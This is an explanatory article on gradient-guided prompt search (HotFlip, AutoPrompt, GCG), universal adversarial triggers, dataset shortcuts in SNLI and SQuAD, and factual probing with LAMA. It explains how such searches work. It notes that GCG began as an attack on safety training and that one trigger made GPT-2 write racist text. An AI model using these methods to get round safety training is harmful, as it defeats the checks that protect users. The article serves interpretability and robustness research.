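# Discrete prompt search as a probe of the hidden features language models rely on

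## How prompt search works and what a non-human feature would be

Discrete prompt search methods look for text that makes a language model behave in a chosen way. A person picks an objective, such as making the model answer with a certain sentence, and a program tries strings of text until one scores well. The strings it finds usually look like gibberish and mix word fragments, punctuation and several languages, but the model responds to many of them much as it would to a clear instruction. Researchers have used these prompts to get past safety training, measure what a model knows and look for hidden behaviour.

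If a model responds reliably to text that means nothing to people, it may have learned patterns that predict well but that people do not notice or use. Such a pattern would be a non-human feature. An auditor trying to find out what a model does would miss it by only reading prompts and answers. But gibberish can also work for less interesting reasons, and telling the explanations apart takes some knowledge of how the search works.

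### From text to a loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) gives the vocabulary size as about 30,000 for the Llama models and 65,536 for the Falcon models. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. The later layers use the embeddings of all the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

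The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, if the model gives the first token of a two-token output a probability of 0.5 and the second a probability of 0.2, the output has a probability of 0.1. Search programs use the negative natural logarithm of this probability, called the loss, which is about 2.3 here. An output with a probability of 1 has a loss of zero. Prompt search holds the model fixed and looks for the prompt that gives the target output the lowest loss.

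Training a neural network also means lowering a loss, usually by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, that show how the loss changes when that number changes slightly. A training program moves every number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. This doesn't work on tokens, because nothing in the vocabulary lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". A program can run gradient descent on the embeddings instead, but the result is a "soft prompt", a series of vectors that match no tokens. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, prefer "hard prompts" made of real tokens, because people can inspect them more easily and enter them into other models.

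A program could find the best single change to a prompt by trying every possible swap, but for a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it would have to run the model a million times. A search may need a thousand such changes.

### The gradient-guided swap

Gradient-guided methods use the slopes as a rough guide to which swaps deserve a test. The program runs the model forward once to get the loss, then backward once to get the gradient g of the loss with respect to the embedding at a given position. If e is the embedding of the present token and e′ that of a candidate, the estimate is

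change in loss ≈ (e′ − e) · g

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the estimate in exactly this form, to choose the token replacements that would most harm a second model trained on the altered text. The formula is a first-order approximation. It treats the loss as a flat slope, which is accurate close to the starting point and less so further away, and a jump from one token to another can be long.

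Programs get the estimates for the whole vocabulary at once by replacing the table lookup of a token's embedding with a multiplication, as *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) explains. The lookup has no gradient. Multiplying the table by a "one-hot" vector, a list with a 1 at the token's place and zeros everywhere else, gives the same result and does have a gradient. One backward pass therefore yields an estimate for every vocabulary entry at every position.

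A made-up example with two-dimensional embeddings shows the whole step. Only one token in the prompt can change. It is currently "cup", whose embedding is (1, 2). The loss for any embedding (x, y) is 1.3 + ½(x − 2)² + ½(y − 1)². For "cup", the loss is 2.3, so the target output has a probability of 0.10. The slopes at that point are x − 2 = −1 and y − 1 = 1, so the gradient is g = (−1, 1). Four other tokens are available.

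| Candidate | Embedding | Move from "cup" | Estimated change | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | (2.9, 1.8) | (1.9, −0.2) | −2.1 | 0.2 | 2.03 |
| boat | (1.8, 1.3) | (0.8, −0.7) | −1.5 | 0.8 | 1.37 |
| seed | (0.5, 1.2) | (−0.5, −0.8) | −0.3 | 2.0 | 2.45 |
| moss | (1.4, 2.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | +0.2 | 2.5 | 2.76 |

For "lamp", the estimate is 1.9 × (−1) + (−0.2) × 1 = −2.1. With a shortlist of two, the program keeps "lamp" and "boat" and runs the model forward on each. The true losses are 2.03 for "lamp" and 1.37 for "boat", so it swaps in "boat", which raises the probability of the target from 0.10 to 0.26. "Lamp" had the better estimate, but its embedding is so far along the slope that it overshoots the low point. "Seed" also had a favourable estimate, but it would have raised the loss. The program then computes a new gradient at "boat" and repeats the process.

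With real models the estimate is even rougher. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking of swaps with the true ranking and found that the gradient picked the best swap 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. Cardoso and colleagues ran a similar check on 50 internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Within the shortlist, swaps that improved the prompt were almost as common at low gradient ranks as at high ones, although the largest improvements clustered near the top. The gradient also underestimated many good tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

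The outcome of a search therefore depends heavily on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues restarted the search from the same initial prompt, the final scores typically differed by a fifth of the highest score from ordinary text. A failed search is thus weak evidence that no suitable prompt exists.

### From HotFlip to GCG

The method began with changes to single characters. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used the gradient to find character changes that mislead a classifier of news topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a sentence about the South African township of Soweto moved the classifier from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the gradient to search for prompts, shortlisting tokens and then checking each one with a forward pass. They looked for a few "trigger" tokens that would help a model on every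 input of a task. With "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" after each film review, the language model RoBERTa classified 91% of reviews correctly, against 85% with a prompt they had written by hand. They also used the method to retrieve facts. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 as an attack on safety training, makes one change to AutoPrompt's search. It considers every position at each step instead of picking one in advance and looking for the best token there. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), this gives much better results for the same amount of computation.

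In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and James Zou (2024) applied GCG to harmless target texts, among others. Their search starts from 20 exclamation marks. Each step uses the gradients to shortlist promising tokens for every position, then tests 256 single-token swaps with forward passes and keeps the best. The search runs for 1,000 steps, or about 256,000 tests per prompt.

The targets were 200 sentences from Wikipedia, 200 news headlines and 200 opening sentences of company emails. A search counted as a success only if the model's reply contained the target word for word. With Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, the search succeeded for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences, 40% of the headlines and 35% of the email sentences. With LLaMA2-7B, it succeeded for 40%, 29% and 20%. Lengthening the prompt to 30 tokens raised LLaMA2-7B's rate to 67% on Wikipedia and 47% on headlines. These models are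 small and, by late 2026, old, but the results show that GCG can often force a model to produce an arbitrary harmless sentence, though it also often fails.

### Useful features that people do not see

The idea that a model may depend on patterns invisible to people comes from research on images. An adversarial example is an image with a change too slight for people to notice that makes a classifier give the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the change often alters a real signal that helps the classifier label ordinary images correctly. Earlier explanations tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations.

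Their definitions cover a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. In words, the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful if this holds even after an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to each input:

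E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. For example, suppose the two classes are equally common and f, which is always +1 or −1, matches the label on 90% of images. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an imperceptible change can always give f the wrong sign, the second average falls to −1. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will still use f, because that training rewards accuracy but not robustness.

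To show that such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on images that looked mislabelled. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and chose a wrong class for each training image. They altered the image very slightly until an existing classifier assigned it to that class, then labelled it as that class. A person looking at the new training set would see, for example, an obvious dog labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

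| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed assignment is the harsher test because it gives every dog the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned from the visible content would be systematically wrong on the test photographs. The new classifier still scored 43.7%, so it learned a good deal from the invisible changes. With random labels, the visible content can still reveal a little about the label, a problem that Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

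The result drew objections at once. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built a large set of adversarial images that do not work through useful features, though *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* does not claim that all of them do. He searched for changes that would fool one classifier but not ten others trained on the same task. The resulting images fooled their target 98.6% of the time and almost never fooled a newly trained classifier. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, using the fixed assignment, the new classifier scored 2.5% on the true labels, which is below chance, compared with 23.7% for ordinary adversarial images. His images taught the new classifier nothing about the true classes, so they exploited quirks of the one classifier he attacked.

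Another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, pointed out that a new classifier can learn from mislabelled images that have no adversarial changes. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the labels there too pass on useful features from the first classifier, as they had proposed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) set a stricter standard, that a model should be able to learn good general representations from these features alone if they are as useful as natural ones.

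More recent work suggests that both sides were partly right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the relabelling result and then sorted adversarial images by whether they also changed the answers of four more copies of the attacked classifier, trained from different random starting points. Where an image did, they took the alteration to have changed a feature of the data. The weakest alterations often exploited quirks of one set of weights, while stronger ones mostly changed features of the data. When they cropped, flipped or slightly rotated the images, ordinary adversarial images kept the false label 95% of the time, while those chosen not to affect other copies went back to the true label in 86% of cases.

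*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a different mechanism. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features overlap, and an attacker can then activate many unrelated features slightly so that their overlaps add up to a large error. On this account, altered images can still teach a new classifier because the interfering features are useful ones, and the alteration need not match any single hidden pattern in the data. Gorton and Lewis note that the field has no agreed explanation, so the interpretation of the image result remains disputed even though the experiment is well replicated.

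### What the same claim would require of text

For an optimized prompt to reveal a non-human feature, three things would have to be true. Training documents that contain the pattern in the prompt must continue in the relevant way more often than documents that do not. People must not use the pattern. Models from different teams or training runs must share it, since a regularity in the data should be available to all of them.

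Web formatting is a possible example of a non-human feature. Some of the prompts that Cherepanova and Zou found for Wikipedia sentences contain strings such as "wiki", "Category" and "nbsp", a code for a space in web pages. These strings plausibly occur alongside encyclopedia text, and readers skip over them. They are not deeply alien, though, and their presence in a prompt does not prove that they affect the model's output.

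The condition about people is harder to meet for text than for images. In the image experiments, the changes were so small that people still saw the original class, but any changed token is visible, so researchers have to test how readers understand the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this with news items in which they had changed characters. Crowd workers' median accuracy in naming the topic fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%, on items that the classifier now always got wrong. For a prompt that is entirely gibberish, the equivalent test would be whether people can guess the request.

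The simplest rival explanation is that the prompt contains fragments a human can read, and sometimes it plainly does. Melamed and colleagues searched for a prompt that would imitate the instruction "Name two ways to aerate soil." The one they found includes "aerate soil" and, a little later, "ways". For a sentence about Hennepin Avenue, a street in Minneapolis, Cherepanova and Zou obtained a string that includes "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota". A model that responds to these words is doing what a human reader would do with a badly damaged message.

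The other rival explanation is that the prompt exploits a flaw in one model and corresponds to nothing in the data, like Nakkiran's images. The flaw may lie in tokens so rare in the training data that their embeddings are poorly adjusted. Such tokens can have erratic effects. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that optimized prompts use rarer tokens than natural prompts. They suggest that these tokens may be under-trained and therefore give the search a stronger signal.

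A single prompt can combine readable words, accidents and perhaps a non-human feature, and no one test separates them. If a prompt transfers, meaning it has the same effect on a model that wasn't used in the search, that effect is less likely to be a pure accident. Readable fragments could still explain it, because "aerate soil" means the same to every competent model. Transfer is also weaker evidence against an accident when the two models share a tokenizer or much of their training text, since the same tokens may be under-trained in both. The strongest case for a non-human feature would be a prompt that still transfers between unrelated models after someone has removed every readable clue, and whose pattern also predicts the output in the training data.

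### Why one gibberish prompt proves little

Gibberish prompts should exist whatever features a model uses, because there are far more possible ten-token prompts than eight-token outputs. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most likely next token, each prompt leads to exactly one output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰ (about 10⁴⁷) such prompts and 50,000⁸ (about 4 × 10³⁷) such outputs. On average, then, 50,000², or 2.5 billion, prompts produce each output.

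Nearly all of those prompts will be unreadable. If readable English leaves 100 choices for each token, which is a rough guess, then there are 10²⁰ readable prompts of ten tokens, or one in 10²⁷. A search that scores prompts only by the loss is not directed toward the readable ones, so finding one gibberish prompt for a given sentence is very weak evidence about how the model works.

The number of prompts per output probably varies widely around this average. Bhargava and colleagues took short passages from Wikipedia, placed up to ten optimized tokens in front and tried to make a chosen token the most likely to come next. When the chosen token was the one that followed in the article, they succeeded more than 97% of the time on all three models they tested. When they drew the token evenly from the whole range between most and least likely, they succeeded only 46% of the time with Falcon-7b,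 even though by the same arithmetic each token in its vocabulary has on average about 2 × 10⁴³ ten-token prompts. Some of these failures may be cases where a prompt exists but the search missed it. A few common kinds of reply also probably take up a large share of all gibberish prompts. In one failed attempt by Cherepanova and Zou, for example, LLaMA2-7B replied that the input appeared to be "a cryptic message". Outputs that are natural in context seem to be easy to reach and arbitrary ones much harder, so we should expect to find a gibberish prompt for a fluent sentence whether or not the model uses non-human features.

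## Trigger words that exposed shortcuts in a training set

A short string that has the same effect on every input is better evidence of what a model relies on than a gibberish prompt that produces one particular sentence. Many such prompts exist, while the string's effect cannot depend on the details of any one input. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) searched for these strings, called universal triggers, and compared them with the models' training data. On one task, the triggers match the data so closely that this is probably the clearest case of a token search finding a feature.

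### One string for every input

The search minimizes the average loss over a whole dataset:

E[L(ỹ, f(a; t))]

Here t is an input from the dataset, a is the trigger, (a; t) is the input with the trigger in front, f is the model, ỹ is the label the attacker wants and L is the loss for that label. The program starts with filler such as "the the the" and averages the gradient over a batch of inputs to shortlist replacements. It then keeps the candidates with the lowest loss on the batch, so a replacement that helps on a few inputs but hurts on most is discarded. Wallace and colleagues tested each finished trigger on inputs not used in the search.

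A search barred from using words that express sentiment still found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. These words were not traced to anything in the reviews, so the result shows only that a universal trigger exists.

### A single word that changes the label

Natural language inference is the task of deciding how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, relate. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," a hypothesis is an entailment if it must be true, a contradiction if it cannot be, and neutral if it might be. Wallace and colleagues put one extra word in front of every hypothesis in SNLI, a standard dataset for this task. They ran the search on two neural models together, ESIM and Decomposable Attention. They kept a third model out of the search, a version of Decomposable Attention with ELMo, a system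 that represents each word according to the sentence around it.

| True label | Added word | ESIM accuracy | Decomposable Attention accuracy | ELMo version accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (no word) | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | (no word) | 84.62% | 79.71% | 83.04% |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.06% | 15.84% | 28.86% |
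| Contradiction | (no word) | 86.31% | 84.80% | 85.17% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31% | 70.93% | 60.67% |

With "nobody" in front, Decomposable Attention labelled 99.43% of the entailments as contradictions. On entailments, the triggers transferred almost perfectly to the ELMo version, whose accuracy fell by about 90 points on average, slightly more than that of either model used in the search. But all three models were trained on SNLI, so the transfer could come from a regularity in that dataset.

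Some of the drop may also be correct behaviour, because "nobody" can change what a hypothesis means. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes the same problem with a fact-checking model. Eight of the 18 top triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "neither", which reversed the meaning of the claims along with the model's answer. When the search also had to preserve the claims' meaning, it found weaker triggers.

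### Counting words by label

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) had already identified the source of the SNLI triggers. A simple classifier trained on the hypotheses without the premises labelled 67% of the test pairs correctly, when it should have done no better than the 34% achieved by always choosing the most common label.

The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the dataset. They read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and many seem to have used simple formulas. They could contradict a caption by adding a negation or saying that the person in it was sleeping, and they could write an entailment by replacing "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example entailment for a caption about two dogs was "There are animals outdoors."

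Gururangan and colleagues measured the tie between a word and a label with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The numerator is the share of hypotheses that contain the word and have the label. The denominator is what that share would be if the word and label were unrelated. PMI is therefore zero when they are unrelated and positive when they occur together more often than chance would predict.

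Take an invented dataset of 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label. The middle columns give the number of hypotheses that contain each word.

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | PMI with contradiction | PMI after adding 100 to each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| outdoors | 80 | 25 | 15 | −0.98 | −0.20 |
| nobody | 1 | 2 | 57 | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| teapot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.01 |

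"Nobody" appears in 60 of the 3,000 hypotheses (0.02), and 57 of those 60 are contradictions (0.019 of the total). If the word and the label were unrelated, the second share would be 0.02 × ⅓ = 0.0067. The actual share is 2.85 times that, and the natural logarithm of 2.85 is 1.05. "Teapot" scores even higher based on a single sentence, which is why Gururangan and colleagues add 100 to every count before calculating. The last column also adds 100 and still treats the three labels as equally common.

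Wallace and colleagues ranked every word in SNLI by its pointwise mutual information with each label, then checked where their triggers fell. All ten triggers they list for contradiction are above the 97th percentile, with "nobody" at the top. "Cats" is also among them, probably because so many of the captions describe dogs.

They also tried the reverse, taking high-PMI words straight from the counts and adding them to entailments without any search. Decomposable Attention's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no" and to 1.45% with "tv". This is better evidence than the original attack because the word counts predicted how the model would behave, and because "tv" is not a negation, so a change of meaning can hardly explain the drop.

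The match is weaker for entailment, where only five of the ten listed triggers are above the 95th percentile. These triggers also mostly failed to change other labels to entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models rely on words shared between premise and hypothesis, and no fixed word can increase that overlap for every pair.

A strong trigger may matter little on ordinary text, because PMI measures how informative a word is when it appears, however rare it is. In the invented table, "nobody" has nearly the highest possible PMI, but its usefulness, as the image research defines it, is only 0.18 when contradiction is coded as +1 and the other labels as −1. In SNLI, none of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction appears in more than 3.2% of the contradictions.

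Together, though, such clues did seem to raise the models' scores. Gururangan and colleagues found that the Decomposable Attention model got 92.4% of pairs right when their classifier could predict the label from the hypothesis alone, and 69.4% of the rest. Some of the gap may be because the remaining pairs are harder in other ways.

### Question answering is less tidy

SQuAD is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, which a model answers by marking a stretch of the paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer, such as "new york" for every "where" question, and searched for words to put around it. One trigger, placed at the start of each paragraph, was "; into where : new york where people where where". They searched with two copies of a model called BiDAF and tested the triggers on three other models.

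Each cell below shows the share of questions for which the model returned exactly the false answer, first with only that answer before the paragraph, then with the whole trigger before it.

| Question | BiDAF | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with character input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% → 31.6% | 3.2% → 14.2% | 12.9% → 49.7% | 0.0% → 20.6% |
| Who | 13.8% → 34.4% | 14.5% → 28.9% | 1.0% → 7.3% | 10.4% → 33.5% |
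| When | 28.6% → 39.4% | 19.2% → 25.1% | 26.5% → 24.8% | 7.7% → 18.4% |
| Where | 16.9% → 42.9% | 5.4% → 14.4% | 0.6% → 30.7% | 0.2% → 8.4% |

Without any trigger, BiDAF answered 60.0% of "where" questions and 80.6% of "when" questions exactly right. The triggers transfer, but unevenly. On "when" questions, the ELMo version returned the false answer slightly less often with the trigger than without it. The researchers shortened the trigger for "why" questions by querying the ELMo version itself, so the paper's headline figure of 72% for those questions overstates how well triggers transfer without such queries.

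Word counts explain only part of this. The "why" trigger includes "because", which has the highest PMI of any word just before the answer to a "why" question. But the "when" trigger includes "bani" and "evergreen", which never occur near answers to "when" questions. When Wallace and colleagues built triggers from high-PMI words alone, the best one for "where" questions worked on BiDAF 19.9% of the time, barely more than "new york" by itself.

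More of the effect comes from a cruder shortcut, in which the model seems to pick out text that could be a place or a date and make too little use of the rest of the question. When every question was cut down to its question word, the triggers succeeded 100% of the time for "who", "when" and "where". Part of each trigger was also specific to BiDAF. Removing any one token weakened the trigger on BiDAF, but removing certain tokens strengthened it on the ELMo version.

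### Hidden from people or only overlooked

The word "nobody" predicts a label in the training data, and three models react to it. Its status as a non-human feature is doubtful only because of the condition about people. Someone comparing one premise with one hypothesis would not use the word as a cue and might never notice the pattern. But a simple word count reveals it, and the explanation is easy to understand because the pattern began as a habit of human writers, so "shortcut" is a better name for it. Gururangan and colleagues had listed the word a year before the search found it, so the experiment shows that a search can recover a known shortcut more than that it can discover an unknown one.

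*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes a stricter view, arguing that in complex language tasks every simple correlation between a feature and a label is spurious. On that view, the correlation between "nobody" and a label is a defect of the dataset, however well the word predicts the labels there and whether or not people can see the pattern.

GPT-2, a text generator from 2019, was the closest to today's language models among those Wallace and colleagues attacked. Their six-token trigger made it write racist text and had a similar effect on a version about three times as large. They call the trigger nonsensical and do not connect it to any statistic of the training data. The approach that worked for SNLI needs a small set of labels and a dataset whose words researchers can count, and general language models seldom have either.

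### Deleting words instead of adding them

A year earlier, Feng and Wallace had worked with other colleagues on a method that reached strange inputs from the opposite direction. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) started with an ordinary input and repeatedly deleted one of the least important words, as long as the model's answer stayed the same. A word's importance is the fall in the model's confidence when that word is missing:

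importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

where x is the input and y the model's original answer. The gradient gives a quick estimate for all the words at once.

This procedure, input reduction, cut SQuAD questions to 2.3 words on average and SNLI hypotheses to 1.5. For example, it reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, Tesla's Colorado Springs experiments, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

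Feng and colleagues tested whether the remaining words meant anything to people, using 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowd workers answered the full versions and another answered the reduced ones.

| Task | People, full input | People, reduced input | People, reduced input after extra training of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer) | 80.6% | 31.7% | 51.6% |
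| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| Questions about images | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

The model got all the reduced inputs right by construction. People did far worse on questions and entailments, but hardly worse on neutral pairs. They also had almost no preference between the reduced inputs and versions with words deleted at random, except on image questions, where they chose the reduced input 61.6% of the time.

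Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence rather than hidden clues in the leftover words, because nothing in training teaches the model to become unsure when an input stops making sense. This is plausible for SQuAD, where the paragraph stays intact and may contain one span that looks like an answer to almost any question. If so, the model needs very little of the question, and "did" may carry no information. On SNLI, a second architecture gave 81.3% of the reduced inputs the same label, which could reflect shortcuts in the shared training data.

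The last column of the table supports the overconfidence explanation. Feng and colleagues trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs, then ran the reduction again. It stopped earlier, leaving about five words per SQuAD question, and cut the Tesla question to "spend Astor money on ?". Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, so it did not depend on the models being confident about fragments.

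Newer models also tolerate heavy cuts to their prompts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) removed characters from prompts that contain worked examples, as long as the content of the output stayed the same. It could remove 65% of the characters on average, and 87% for Llama-3.3-70B. Much of the removed text was probably redundant, because worked examples repeat one pattern several times.

### Shortcuts in newer data and models

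*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trained a classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone and again found "nobody", "not" and "never" among its strongest signs of contradiction. Replacing crowd workers with a language model does little to remove these shortcuts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 72% on SNLI's test pairs and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4.

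Few researchers now look for such shortcuts with token search. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read training examples and propose surface patterns, each with a short program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. The method then edits texts to test whether the pattern changes a classifier's answer. The resulting descriptions are readable, but the method can find only patterns that the language model proposes.

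The recent experiment most similar to the 2019 one studied reward models, which score replies during chatbot training and are meant to stand in for human preferences. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 per model, as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used GCG to search for longer replies. One high-scoring reply to "What is the worst thing ever?" ended with "This famous response WINS!", which suggests that the model rewards a confident tone more than an answer.

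Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. For the "greatest thing" question, this held in eight of the ten models, but in only five after Christian and colleagues accounted for common words being more positive. Several models also gave very low scores to the names of minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these names appear unusually often in the replies that human raters rejected. If so, this would be the same kind of shortcut as "nobody", but they did not check by counting words in the training data.

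The recent finding that looks most like a non-human feature came from hand-built sentences. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that models associate a topic with the order of parts of speech in a sentence. Asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?", a model still answered "France". A person might also guess that from "Paris" alone, so the controlled test matters more. The researchers trained the open model OLMo-2 13B on facts, with each type of fact always in its own sentence pattern. The model completed 94% of the facts in the familiar pattern and 40% in a pattern from another topic. Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference, but accuracy fell to 13% with random words in the same pattern, so the pattern alone was not enough. Readers rarely notice the order of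 parts of speech, and a search that swaps one token at a time and scores only the output would do nothing to preserve it.

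## Prompts optimized to retrieve facts

A token search can also help measure how many facts a language model has stored. In AutoPrompt, Shin and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to find prompts that retrieved far more correct answers than hand-written ones. Later experiments suggest that much of the gain came from the facts used in the search rather than from what the model had stored.

The test was LAMA, which Fabio Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. LAMA covers 41 relations with up to 1,000 facts each, and every relation has a hand-written template such as "X was born in Y". A program replaces X with the subject, and the model has to fill in Y with a single token. BERT, a 2018 model from Google that predicts missing words, got 31.1% of the facts right with these templates.

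A wrong answer doesn't prove that BERT lacks the fact, because a different wording might have retrieved it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore treat a model's score on factual prompts as a lower bound on its knowledge in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* They gathered other wordings by text mining and paraphrasing. Using the best single wording for each relation raised BERT's score to 34.1%, and combining answers from several wordings raised it to 39.6%.

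Shin and colleagues dropped the requirement that the prompt be readable. They placed five or seven trigger tokens between the subject and the blank, using the same tokens for every subject in a relation. They searched for tokens that made the correct answers likely on up to 1,000 training facts, none of which appear in the LAMA test. BERT then scored 42.9% with five tokens and 43.3% with seven.

The table shows some of the five-token prompts, with BERT's accuracy on a subset of LAMA.

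| Relation | Hand-written prompt | Accuracy | Optimized prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genre | X plays Y music | 0.7% | X freaking genre orchestra fiction acid Y | 60.0% |
| Position in a team | X plays in Y position | 0.5% | X played colors skier ↔ defensive Y | 41.7% |
| Citizenship | X is Y citizen | 0.0% | X m³ badminton pieces internationally representing Y | 46.1% |
| Native language | The native language of X is Y | 74.5% | X PA communerug speaks proper Y | 84.9% |
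| Capital | X is the capital of Y | 81.1% | X boasts native territory traditionally called Y | 63.3% |

Most of these strings contain a word that a person would connect with the relation, such as "orchestra", "speaks" or "representing". Some of the hand-written prompts in the table were weak. "X is Y citizen" calls for an adjective, but LAMA accepts only the name of the country, so BERT got all of these facts wrong. Jiang and colleagues' wording, "X is a citizen of Y", scored 41.5% on the full test without any gibberish. Where the hand-written prompt was clear, as with capitals, the optimized one sometimes did much worse.

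### How an answer can get into the prompt

Shin and colleagues foresaw that the search might inflate accuracy by putting common answers in the prompt, so they barred proper nouns and every token that was a correct answer in the training facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen's *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) showed that these exclusions were not enough.

Five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 hold at most 78 bits of information, about as much as ten typed characters. That is far too little to list the birthplaces of a thousand people, and the search did not use the test facts. But five tokens could still encode a rule such as "always answer French", which would be right for 60% of the people in LAMA's native-language questions.

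To find out how far such rules could go, Zhong and colleagues fitted two simple programs to the training facts, with no language model involved. The first always gave the most common answer for the relation and got 17.3% of LAMA right. The second also looked at the words in the subject's name. It chose the answer o with the highest value of

P(o | r) × P(o | w₁) × P(o | w₂) × …

where r is the relation, w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the name, and the program estimates each probability by counting. This raised the score to 24.6%. For example, the program learned that organizations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA, and that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. It got 62.0% of the manufacturers right, compared with 8.9% for the most common answer alone.

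The optimized prompts used these regularities too. The team-position prompt in the table made BERT answer "midfielder" for almost every player. Midfielders make up 41.7% of the players in the test, which is exactly the prompt's score. The apparent gain of 41 points is therefore not evidence of what BERT has stored about any individual player. Zhong and colleagues often couldn't tell how a prompt produced its most common answer, but here the prompt's last word, "defensive", may be a clue, since "defensive midfielder" is a common phrase in football.

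AutoPrompt found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. For five of these relations, the answers were "jazz", "politician", "IBM", "piano" and "bishop". Readable prompts can have the same problem to a lesser degree. LAMA's template "X has the position of Y" led BERT to answer "bishop" 9.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' procedure chose a version with "a" before Y, which led BERT to answer "bishop" 50.9% of the time, though only 27.3% of the people were bishops.

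### Searching on a model that has no facts

Zhong and colleagues then ran the searches on a copy of BERT whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. This copy had learned nothing, so any correct answers had to come from the facts used in the search. They tested AutoPrompt and their own method, OptiPrompt, which optimizes soft prompts.

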